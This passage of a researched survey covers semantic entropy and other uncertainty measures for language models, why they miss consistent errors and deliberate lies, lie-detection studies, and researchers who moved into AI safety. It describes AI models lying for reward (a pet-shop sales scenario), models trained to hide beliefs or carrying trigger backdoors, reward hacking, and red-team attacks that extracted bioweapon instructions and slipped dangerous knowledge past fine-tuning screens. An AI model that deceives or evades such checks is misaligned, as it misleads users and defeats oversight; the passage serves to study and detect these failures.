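where $x$ is the question and $p(c|x)$ the probability that an answer falls in group $c$. The simplest estimate of $p(c|x)$ is the share of the sampled answers in the group, which requires no access to the model's internal probabilities. If all ten answers mean the same, the semantic entropy is zero. If eight mean one thing and two another, it is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings give log 10, or 2.30.

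*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) identifies semantic entropy as the aleatoric term of the formula that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because semantic entropy is computed with one fixed set of weights. The epistemic term would again require an average over a posterior. Yet the Oxford researchers use semantic entropy to find questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, which is usually a matter of epistemic uncertainty. They do not try to separate the two kinds. As a result, a question with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, can produce high semantic entropy even if the model always answers correctly.

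In the 2023 experiments, a model with 30 billion parameters answered about 8,000 trivia questions and 8,000 questions about a passage of text. Its ten answers to each trivia question had an average of 1.89 different meanings when it got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passage questions. The number of different meanings alone had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66.

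*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported the larger test. It compared semantic entropy with three other methods on six models and five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematical problems. The AUROC was averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

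| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | The meanings of ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when it sees an answer beside other answers it has sampled | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | The probabilities of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's last internal state | 0.687 |

The method clearly outperforms the others, but a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers would also flag about 38% of the right ones, by the same bell-curve estimate used for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Some of the false alarms come from how the program groups answers. In one example, a model gave the date of a television launch as 1 October 1998 twice and as 1998 once, and the program counted the difference as uncertainty.

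A longer text makes many claims, and a model may order them differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little about them online, and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

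### Cheaper versions

Sampling five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation needed for each question by about the same number. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues, also from Gal's group, estimated semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a question. They computed the semantic entropy of many questions by sampling, divided the questions into high and low, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the group from the hidden states. The trained probe can make a prediction from a single answer, or even before the model writes its first token.

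The researchers tested whether the probe tracked uncertainty by adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

On familiar kinds of question, the semantic entropy probe did about as well as a probe trained to predict whether answers are correct. On kinds of question missing from the training data, its AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. It did not match the full sampling method, so a developer has to choose between higher accuracy and less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents an intermediate option, a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

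### Guesses, mistakes and lies

People often call any false output from a language model a hallucination. Farquhar and his co-authors target only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude consistent errors caused by mistakes in the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases "when the LLM 'lies' in pursuit of a reward". They think these have different causes and need separate treatment. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had already written in 2023 that deception is "something which our method does not protect against".

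Suppose someone asks four models for the capital of Australia, ten times each:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer and gives it | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.03 |
| Learned the wrong answer | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the answer but learned to say Sydney | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy identifies the guessing model but gives the honest, mistaken and lying models the same score, because it measures only the spread of the answers.

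### Consistent mistakes

How much this matters depends on how many errors are consistent. In the *Nature* experiments, semantic entropy did better than the embedding regression, even though the regression could in principle learn to spot any kind of error. Farquhar and his co-authors inferred that confabulations were a main category of error. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues counted errors in nine models of different sizes. They called a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and fifteen sampled answers all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models or slightly more common.

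A larger model may therefore make fewer errors while a detector catches a smaller share of them. If a small model makes 60 errors that vary between samples and 20 that stay the same, and a larger model makes 10 that vary and 20 that stay the same, the share that resampling could reveal falls from 75% to 33%.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on a set of science questions.

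| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Answer's probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

The collapse in the first row follows partly from the definition. Tan and his co-authors selected errors where the answers didn't vary, but the correct answers they compared them with could vary, so semantic entropy could hardly have ranked them properly. The drop in the other rows is more informative, since most of those methods don't depend on variation between samples.

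The last row comes from giving the first model's answer to a second language model and reading the second model's hidden states as well. This helps because the two models seldom make the same errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The ensembles of reward models shared tendencies because they had learned from the same human preferences, while these models came from different companies. Tan and colleagues got the best results with a larger second model from a different family.

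Models from different companies may still share an error that is common in their training text. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the average semantic entropy on these questions was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Incorrect answers had higher entropy, as expected, but semantic entropy distinguished them from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the hidden states.

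Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that this reasoning makes errors more consistent from one sample to the next. It also cites a study by Ding that took 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the model favouring a position in the list.

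### Why a lie can look certain

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a lie as a false answer to a question that the model answers correctly under ordinary conditions. Researchers can apply this definition without guessing at the model's intentions. The mostly Oxford team included Gal, Owain Evans and Jan Brauner. In one test case, GPT-3.5 plays a pet shop salesperson who has to meet a quota, and tells a buyer that an unhealthy breed of dog is known for its "longevity and robust health".

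Suppose a developer trained such a salesperson with a reward for every sale. Training raises the probability of whatever the model wrote before a sale. If claims of good health sell more dogs, the model may end up making them 99% of the time. Its semantic entropy would then be about 0.06 nats, lower than that of an honest model whose answers vary between two descriptions of a disease. The reward has made the answer more certain without changing what the model would say about the breed in an ordinary conversation.

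Some lies would vary from one sampled answer to the next. A model told only to lie about the capital of France can name any other city, and answers spread evenly over five cities would have a semantic entropy of 1.61. Semantic entropy might catch such lies, but a lie told for a purpose usually has to be a particular falsehood.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares honest and deceptive answers by the entropy of the token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, read from the model's internal layers. On one data set, entropy was higher for deceptive answers in the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and lower in those with 12 and 27 billion. The researchers also trained probes to recognise deception from the hidden states. Removing everything related to entropy from those states barely affected the probes, so whatever they detected was not uncertainty. The researchers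 suspect it was partly style, such as shorter or more hedged replies.

### Catching lies with further questions

Resampling a suspicious answer may only produce the lie again, but asking unrelated questions can help detect it. Pacchiardi and his co-authors built a lie detector that follows a suspicious answer with 48 fixed yes/no questions, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia or whether it is ever wrong to lie. Some of the questions have no sensible answer. They reset the conversation between questions, so that each one directly follows the suspicious answer. A simple classifier then estimates the probability of a lie from the 48 replies.

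They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 with instructions to lie about facts, and then tried it on other kinds of lie. The results are AUROCs:

- On topics missing from the training data, the average was above 0.99.
- On four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie, without any instruction to do so, it ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.
- In role-playing scenarios where lying served a goal, as in the pet shop, it was 0.76.
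- When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, it was 0.42, worse than chance.

Replacing the yes/no replies with the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" raised the last figure to 0.74. The model's uncertainty therefore helped to detect lies, but it was uncertainty about unrelated questions, not about the lie. Simply asking GPT-3.5 whether it had just lied never produced an admission, and when questioned about its lies, it reaffirmed them in more than 80% of cases.

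When the researchers took conversations with truthful models and replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still reported a low probability of lying. It seems to measure how likely the model is to go on lying rather than whether its answers are false, so it can miss a model that lies once and is then honest. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test lies that arise as a by-product of reinforcement learning, which is how the salesperson in the example above learned to lie.

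Asking a model about the truth of its answer can also work if the question is worded the right way. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models for two numbers with each answer: reported belief, which is how likely the answer was to be true, and commitment, which is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. When they told Qwen3-32B to give false answers while seeming honest, its commitment averaged 0.44 and its reported belief 0.07. When they also told it to sound as certain as possible, commitment rose to 0.85 and reported belief fell to 0.05, the lowest value possible on either scale.

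They then used scenarios that gave the model some reason to mislead, such as pressure at work, without asking it to say anything false. A second language model read the reasoning and flagged deceptive answers, and its flags agreed well with human judgements. On two benchmarks, low reported belief distinguished flagged answers from the others with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Token probabilities did worse for both models. The paper's highest figure, 0.99, pools results from several prompts, and Asad and colleagues note that it may partly reflect differences between those prompts.

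A well-calibrated model can reveal its own lie, for example by giving a false answer and then reporting a 5% chance that it is true. But calibration does not guarantee honesty. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, even if the other ten are all deliberate falsehoods about one product. The model also generates the confidence figures itself, so if a developer rewarded it whenever people trusted it, training could increase both its lies and its reported confidence in them.

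Asad and colleagues found one case where the signal disappeared. They tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models reported an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers. For one of them, reported belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers comment that these models behave as if they believed the false answer. If so, they belong with the consistently mistaken models and were not lying.

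### Models trained to lie

Lies are hard to tell from learned mistakes, which affects most tests of lie detectors. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still represent it as blue and be lying, but training might also have changed what the model represents or taught it to make the claim by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held a belief contradicting what they said. Cooney, Africa and Irving work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Geoffrey Irving had earlier tested the disagreement between reward models with Gleave.

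They therefore trained 13 models of their own, which reason in writing before they answer. One of them treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms and explains why in its reasoning. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, but answers that it does not. The belief affects the model's behaviour in other tasks and contradicts what it tells the user.

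They tested four detectors: a language model that reads the reasoning, a classifier based on the log-probabilities of replies to follow-up questions, as in Pacchiardi's work, and two probes on the hidden states. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked, and across 31 models they tended to do better on more capable ones. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.50.

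| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| The three that don't read the reasoning | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

Cooney and colleagues point out that the 0.82 is partly an artefact of accepting only models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their reasoning. A model that didn't write its plans down would be harder to catch. This selection problem is difficult to avoid, because showing that a model is lying requires showing that it holds the opposite belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting.

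As with unfamiliar inputs, a weak detector raises many more false alarms than correct ones when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies and the detector classifies 65% of each group correctly, it catches 65 lies and raises 3,465 false alarms. Even at 82%, it would catch 82 lies among almost 1,900 alarms.

Cooney, Africa and Irving distinguish two uses for such detectors. They think it remains plausible that an auditor searching for hidden goals could treat a weak signal as one clue among several. A safety argument might instead depend on a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal", and they conclude that existing detectors are far from supporting this. Low semantic entropy would not support it either, since a model that consistently denied having the goal would get the same score whether the denial was true or false.

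### Agents that act over many steps

Most of these experiments end after one answer, but developers increasingly use language models as agents that call tools, talk to people and take many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on uncertainty still concerns single questions. It lists four difficulties for agents: choosing a measure of uncertainty, combining uncertainty from very different sources, tracking how it changes during an interaction, and the lack of detailed benchmarks.

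The choice of measure depends partly on how much computation it requires. An agent that samples ten versions of each step in a 30-step task needs 300 generations instead of 30. Small uncertainties can also add up across steps, as they do along the layers of a car's software. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 independent steps completes all of them correctly only 36% of the time. But an agent can reduce its uncertainty along the way by asking the user or looking something up, and a score computed once at the start would not take this into account.

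The wording of an agent's next step may also be a poor guide to how uncertain the agent is about its task. *Position*, which proposes putting a small Bayesian controller in charge of language models and tools, points out that a model's token probabilities can be sharp while the whole system remains uncertain about the task. For example, an agent asked to book "the usual hotel" may write the same booking command ten times out of ten without having any record of which hotel the person normally uses. The agent should still ask which hotel the person means, even though the semantic entropy is zero.

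The controller avoids this by tracking the probability of the outcome itself, but it has to decide how much weight to give each report from a model. Suppose it starts with even odds that a program works and consults a model that is right 80% of the time. One favourable report raises the probability to 80%. Three favourable reports, treated as independent, raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. But if the model would repeat any mistake it made about the program, the second and third reports add nothing and the probability should stay at 80%. Papamarkou and his co-authors note that repeated calls can give correlated evidence, and recommend updating cautiously and handing the decision to a person when confidence is fragile.

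A deceptive component is harder to allow for, because a controller uses the component's record to decide how far to trust it. After 1,000 accurate reports on routine matters, a controller that started with no information about the component would estimate about a 99.9% chance that the next report is accurate. That estimate is reasonable for another routine report, but it would be badly wrong for a report on the component's own mistakes if the component misreports them.

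## Researchers who moved into alignment and government

Several people who worked on uncertainty at Cambridge and Oxford later took up alignment research or advised governments on the risks of advanced AI. Perhaps the subject led them there, since it trains people to look for ways a network can be confidently wrong. Or they may already have worried about AI risk and chosen uncertainty as the nearest doctoral topic. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the papers on semantic entropy, has explained his choice publicly. For most of the others, the evidence of their reasons is what they worked on and when.

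### Gal at the Frontier AI Taskforce

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce to build a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI systems. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for it, employed one researcher with experience of such systems, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. On 7 September, Hogarth announced in the department's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that Gal would join as Research Director and keep his post at Oxford.

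The only reason Hogarth gave was that Gal was "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning". He did not mention uncertainty, and the risks he described were that AI systems could increase threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. Gal's college, Christ Church, Oxford, did mention his research, noting in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (2023) that his work on Bayesian deep learning had won him an award from *MIT Technology Review* in 2019. The government badly lacked general machine learning expertise, and it seems to have wanted that from Gal more than any particular method.

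Sources disagree about Gal's current title. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2025, AISI listed Gal, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield as Research Directors. It still gave Gal that title in May 2026, and Christ Church, Oxford has also used it. But Gal's University of Oxford biographies in July 2026, one of them in the first person, call him an Expert Advisor to AISI and a former Research Director of the Taskforce. The biographies are probably right, because an organisation can easily leave an old title on its website, and Gal is unlikely to have called himself an adviser before he became one. They also call him a Professor, while his department's directory still lists him as an Associate Professor.

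At the Taskforce, Gal founded the team that studies safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a model to do harm. One of his doctoral students, Xander Davies, now leads AISI's red team, which attacks these safeguards to find their weaknesses. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 *New York Times* report published in The Indian Express, the team sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This work doesn't require estimating the chatbot's confidence, since one harmful answer shows that a safeguard can fail.

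Gal's own research has moved in the same direction. By a rough sorting, seven of the 18 papers at the top of his OATML publication list in July 2026 are about attacks, misuse or safeguards, and five are about uncertainty or Bayesian methods. The other six are about other subjects, such as finding planets around distant stars. One of the seven, co-written with Irving, describes removing text on dangerous topics from a language model's training data, so that an attacker who retrains the model has less hidden knowledge to recover. Irving had also worked on uncertainty, in the study of reward models with Adam Gleave.

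In another of the seven, Davies, Gal and others attacked services that let customers retrain a company's language model. The company may screen each training example for harmful content, but the attackers passed on dangerous knowledge through small variations in harmless text, so every example looked ordinary. A detector that scores examples one at a time can't catch this, just as it can't catch a reward-hacking model that uses lists more often than people do.

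Two of the five papers on uncertainty deal with alignment problems. One is about choosing which pairs of answers people should compare, a task on which Gleave and Irving's ensembles had done no better than random choice. Gal and his co-authors found that a simple estimate of epistemic uncertainty tends to pick redundant examples, and their method corrects for this. The other paper is about reward models that check each step of a mathematical argument. These models are vulnerable to reward hacking, and the researchers report that accounting for their uncertainty makes them more reliable.

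### Farquhar's reasons

Farquhar cared about AI risk before he studied uncertainty. From 2012 he worked on start-ups in the effective altruism community. He also worked in technology policy, including AI policy, according to the University of Oxford's *Sebastian Farquhar*. Future Impact's *Meet our project leads!* adds that he led the Global Priorities Project, which connected Oxford research with policymakers. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute ran the project jointly. He then took a doctorate under Gal on the role of approximation in Bayesian deep learning.

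Farquhar replied on the Effective Altruism Forum to someone who had doubts about a PhD in the same subject as his. He wrote that he had begun his own PhD "with exactly the same reasoning" as the poster and now shared the doubts about its relevance to long-term safety. He also agreed that existing methods of approximate inference have big flaws.

He still thought the subject worth studying. He argued that probability describes the correct way to learn from evidence, and that many of the ways a highly capable system could fail involve "dangerous mistaken generalization". He did not expect more of today's methods alone to lead to human-level AI, so he warned against choosing a topic to suit the latest systems. He also argued that statistics would remain true and useful after those systems were out of date. His argument about skills holds even if no Bayesian method ever makes an AI system safer.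 But it would apply to any doctorate with enough statistics, so it is a weak reason for choosing uncertainty in particular.

He also hoped to apply ideas from his doctorate. He doubted that exact alignment was possible, and thought that studying approximate inference might help to define an approximate version. The analogy is hard to make precise because approximate inference has the KL divergence, despite its problems with dropout, but nobody has an agreed measure of how far a system is from being aligned.

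The other idea was to search for dangerous failures. Active learning picks informative examples by scoring every candidate, but nobody can score every possible input to a large model. Farquhar had already worked on a related problem with Jannik Kossen and others in Gal's group. Their method, active testing, chooses which test examples people should label, then corrects for the bias this selection introduces. If a tester picks foggy photographs ten times as often as they occur, each one counts a tenth as much towards the error rate.

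Farquhar has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*. He writes in *Sebastian Farquhar*, his profile for the alignment training programme MATS, that his main professional goal is to "reduce the expected harm of catastrophically bad outcomes" from human-level AI. He continued to work on semantic entropy with Gal's group after the move, but his other safety research doesn't depend on uncertainty estimates. ML Anthology's *Farquhar, Sebastian* lists a 2025 paper on MONA, a method for reducing multi-step reward hacking. MONA trains an agent using its overseer's approval of each step and doesn't reward it for what happens later, so the agent gains nothing from an early step that only makes later cheating possible.

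### From Covid statistics to AI risk

Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner, two of Gal's doctoral students, first advised a government about Covid-19. In December 2020 they and Mrinank Sharma, of Oxford's statistics department, published a study in *Science* of how well government measures had worked against the disease. In 2021 Mindermann and Brauner presented related research to the UK Cabinet Office and advised it on mask-wearing, according to OATML's *News*. This work used Bayesian statistics to estimate uncertainty about the effects of policies rather than about a neural network's predictions.

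The three also worked with Farquhar and Gal on choosing training data for large models. Their method, RHO-LOSS (2022), gives each example a score:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=L_{\text{model}}(x,y)-L_{\text{held-out}}(x,y)$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the current loss of the model in training, $L_{\text{held-out}}$ is the loss of a second model trained on separate data, and the score is the first minus the second. Suppose two photographs both have a loss of 4.0 under the model in training. One has the wrong label, so the second model also has a high loss on it, 3.8, and the score is 0.2. The model in training hasn't learned the other photograph yet, but the second model has a loss of only 0.5 on it, so the score is 3.5 and training should use that photograph. BALD separated noise from missing knowledge in a similar way, and here the distinction saves computation.

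Mindermann later became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, working with Yoshua Bengio, according to the newsletter of Oxford's AI governance initiative (AIGI, 2025). Brauner gave talks and workshops on the risks of advanced AI in June 2022, while still a student. In August 2023 he published an article in *TIME* on what extinction risk from AI has in common with its present harms. He also co-wrote the paper on detecting lies by asking unrelated questions.

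Sharma's doctorate included work on Bayesian neural networks, such as a 2023 paper with Farquhar on whether such a network needs a distribution over all of its weights. He joined Anthropic in August 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He left on 9 February 2026 with a letter in which he warned that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. In a passage that The Decoder quoted, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter may explain why he left, but it is not evidence that Bayesian statistics led him to AI safety.

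### Interpretability, governance and Cambridge

Lewis Smith co-wrote the Oxford papers on deep Bayesian networks and on detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance. After his doctorate he trained language models at the company Cohere, then joined DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally. Future Impact describes his career but not his reasons for these moves. Because he went to Cohere first, his career is not a simple example of someone using a doctorate to get into safety research.

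Tim Rudner stayed closest to uncertainty estimation. While he was a student in Gal's group, he lectured on Bayesian deep learning, joined two OECD working groups on AI, and wrote a series of papers explaining AI safety to non-experts. He moved to New York University in 2022 and is now an assistant professor of statistics at the University of Toronto, where his interests include AI safety and governance. In 2025 he gave a talk to OATML on probabilistic methods for language models.

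At Cambridge, Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote his doctorate under Carl Rasmussen on using Bayesian principles to improve uncertainty quantification. According to his university profile, by his final year he had run a reading group called Engineering Safe AI and helped to organise a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning. The dates don't show whether he became interested in uncertainty or AI safety first.

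David Krueger had worked on Bayesian neural networks before he led a group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge. In the same report as Gal's appointment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that Krueger would help the Taskforce plan its research before the government's AI Safety Summit that November. His group still used uncertainty estimates in its experiments with ensembles of reward models, but its CoinRun experiments were about goals, not uncertainty.

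### What a hand-picked list leaves out

Other people from the same groups chose different work. Alex Kendall, who had studied uncertainty in computer vision with Gal, co-founded the driverless-car company Wayve. Driverless cars had featured in Gal's early arguments about safety. Gal's student Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, and another student, Pascal Notin, studies proteins and genetic variants.

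Some careers, such as Clare Lyle's, are hard to classify. She won an Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2020, from a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and later joined DeepMind. Her February 2026 talk to Gal's group was about reinforcement learning, which could improve safety or simply make systems more capable.

The University of Oxford lists 19 past students of Gal, including Farquhar, Smith, Mindermann and Brauner. These four don't show what share of his students moved into AI safety, because this account includes them for their known work on it. Some of the other 15 may have worked on it too, and the list omits Rudner. Even a complete count would need a comparison with students from other machine learning groups, because jobs in AI safety were multiplying at the time, and the Taskforce was hiring as fast as it could in 2023.

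A move into AI safety after a doctorate also does not show that the doctorate caused it. Farquhar and Davies were both clearly interested in AI safety before their doctorates. According to MATS's *Xander Davies*, Davies founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team as an undergraduate, before becoming Gal's student. By then Gal's group was publishing widely on attacks and misuse, so a student who cared about AI risk could join it without working on uncertainty.
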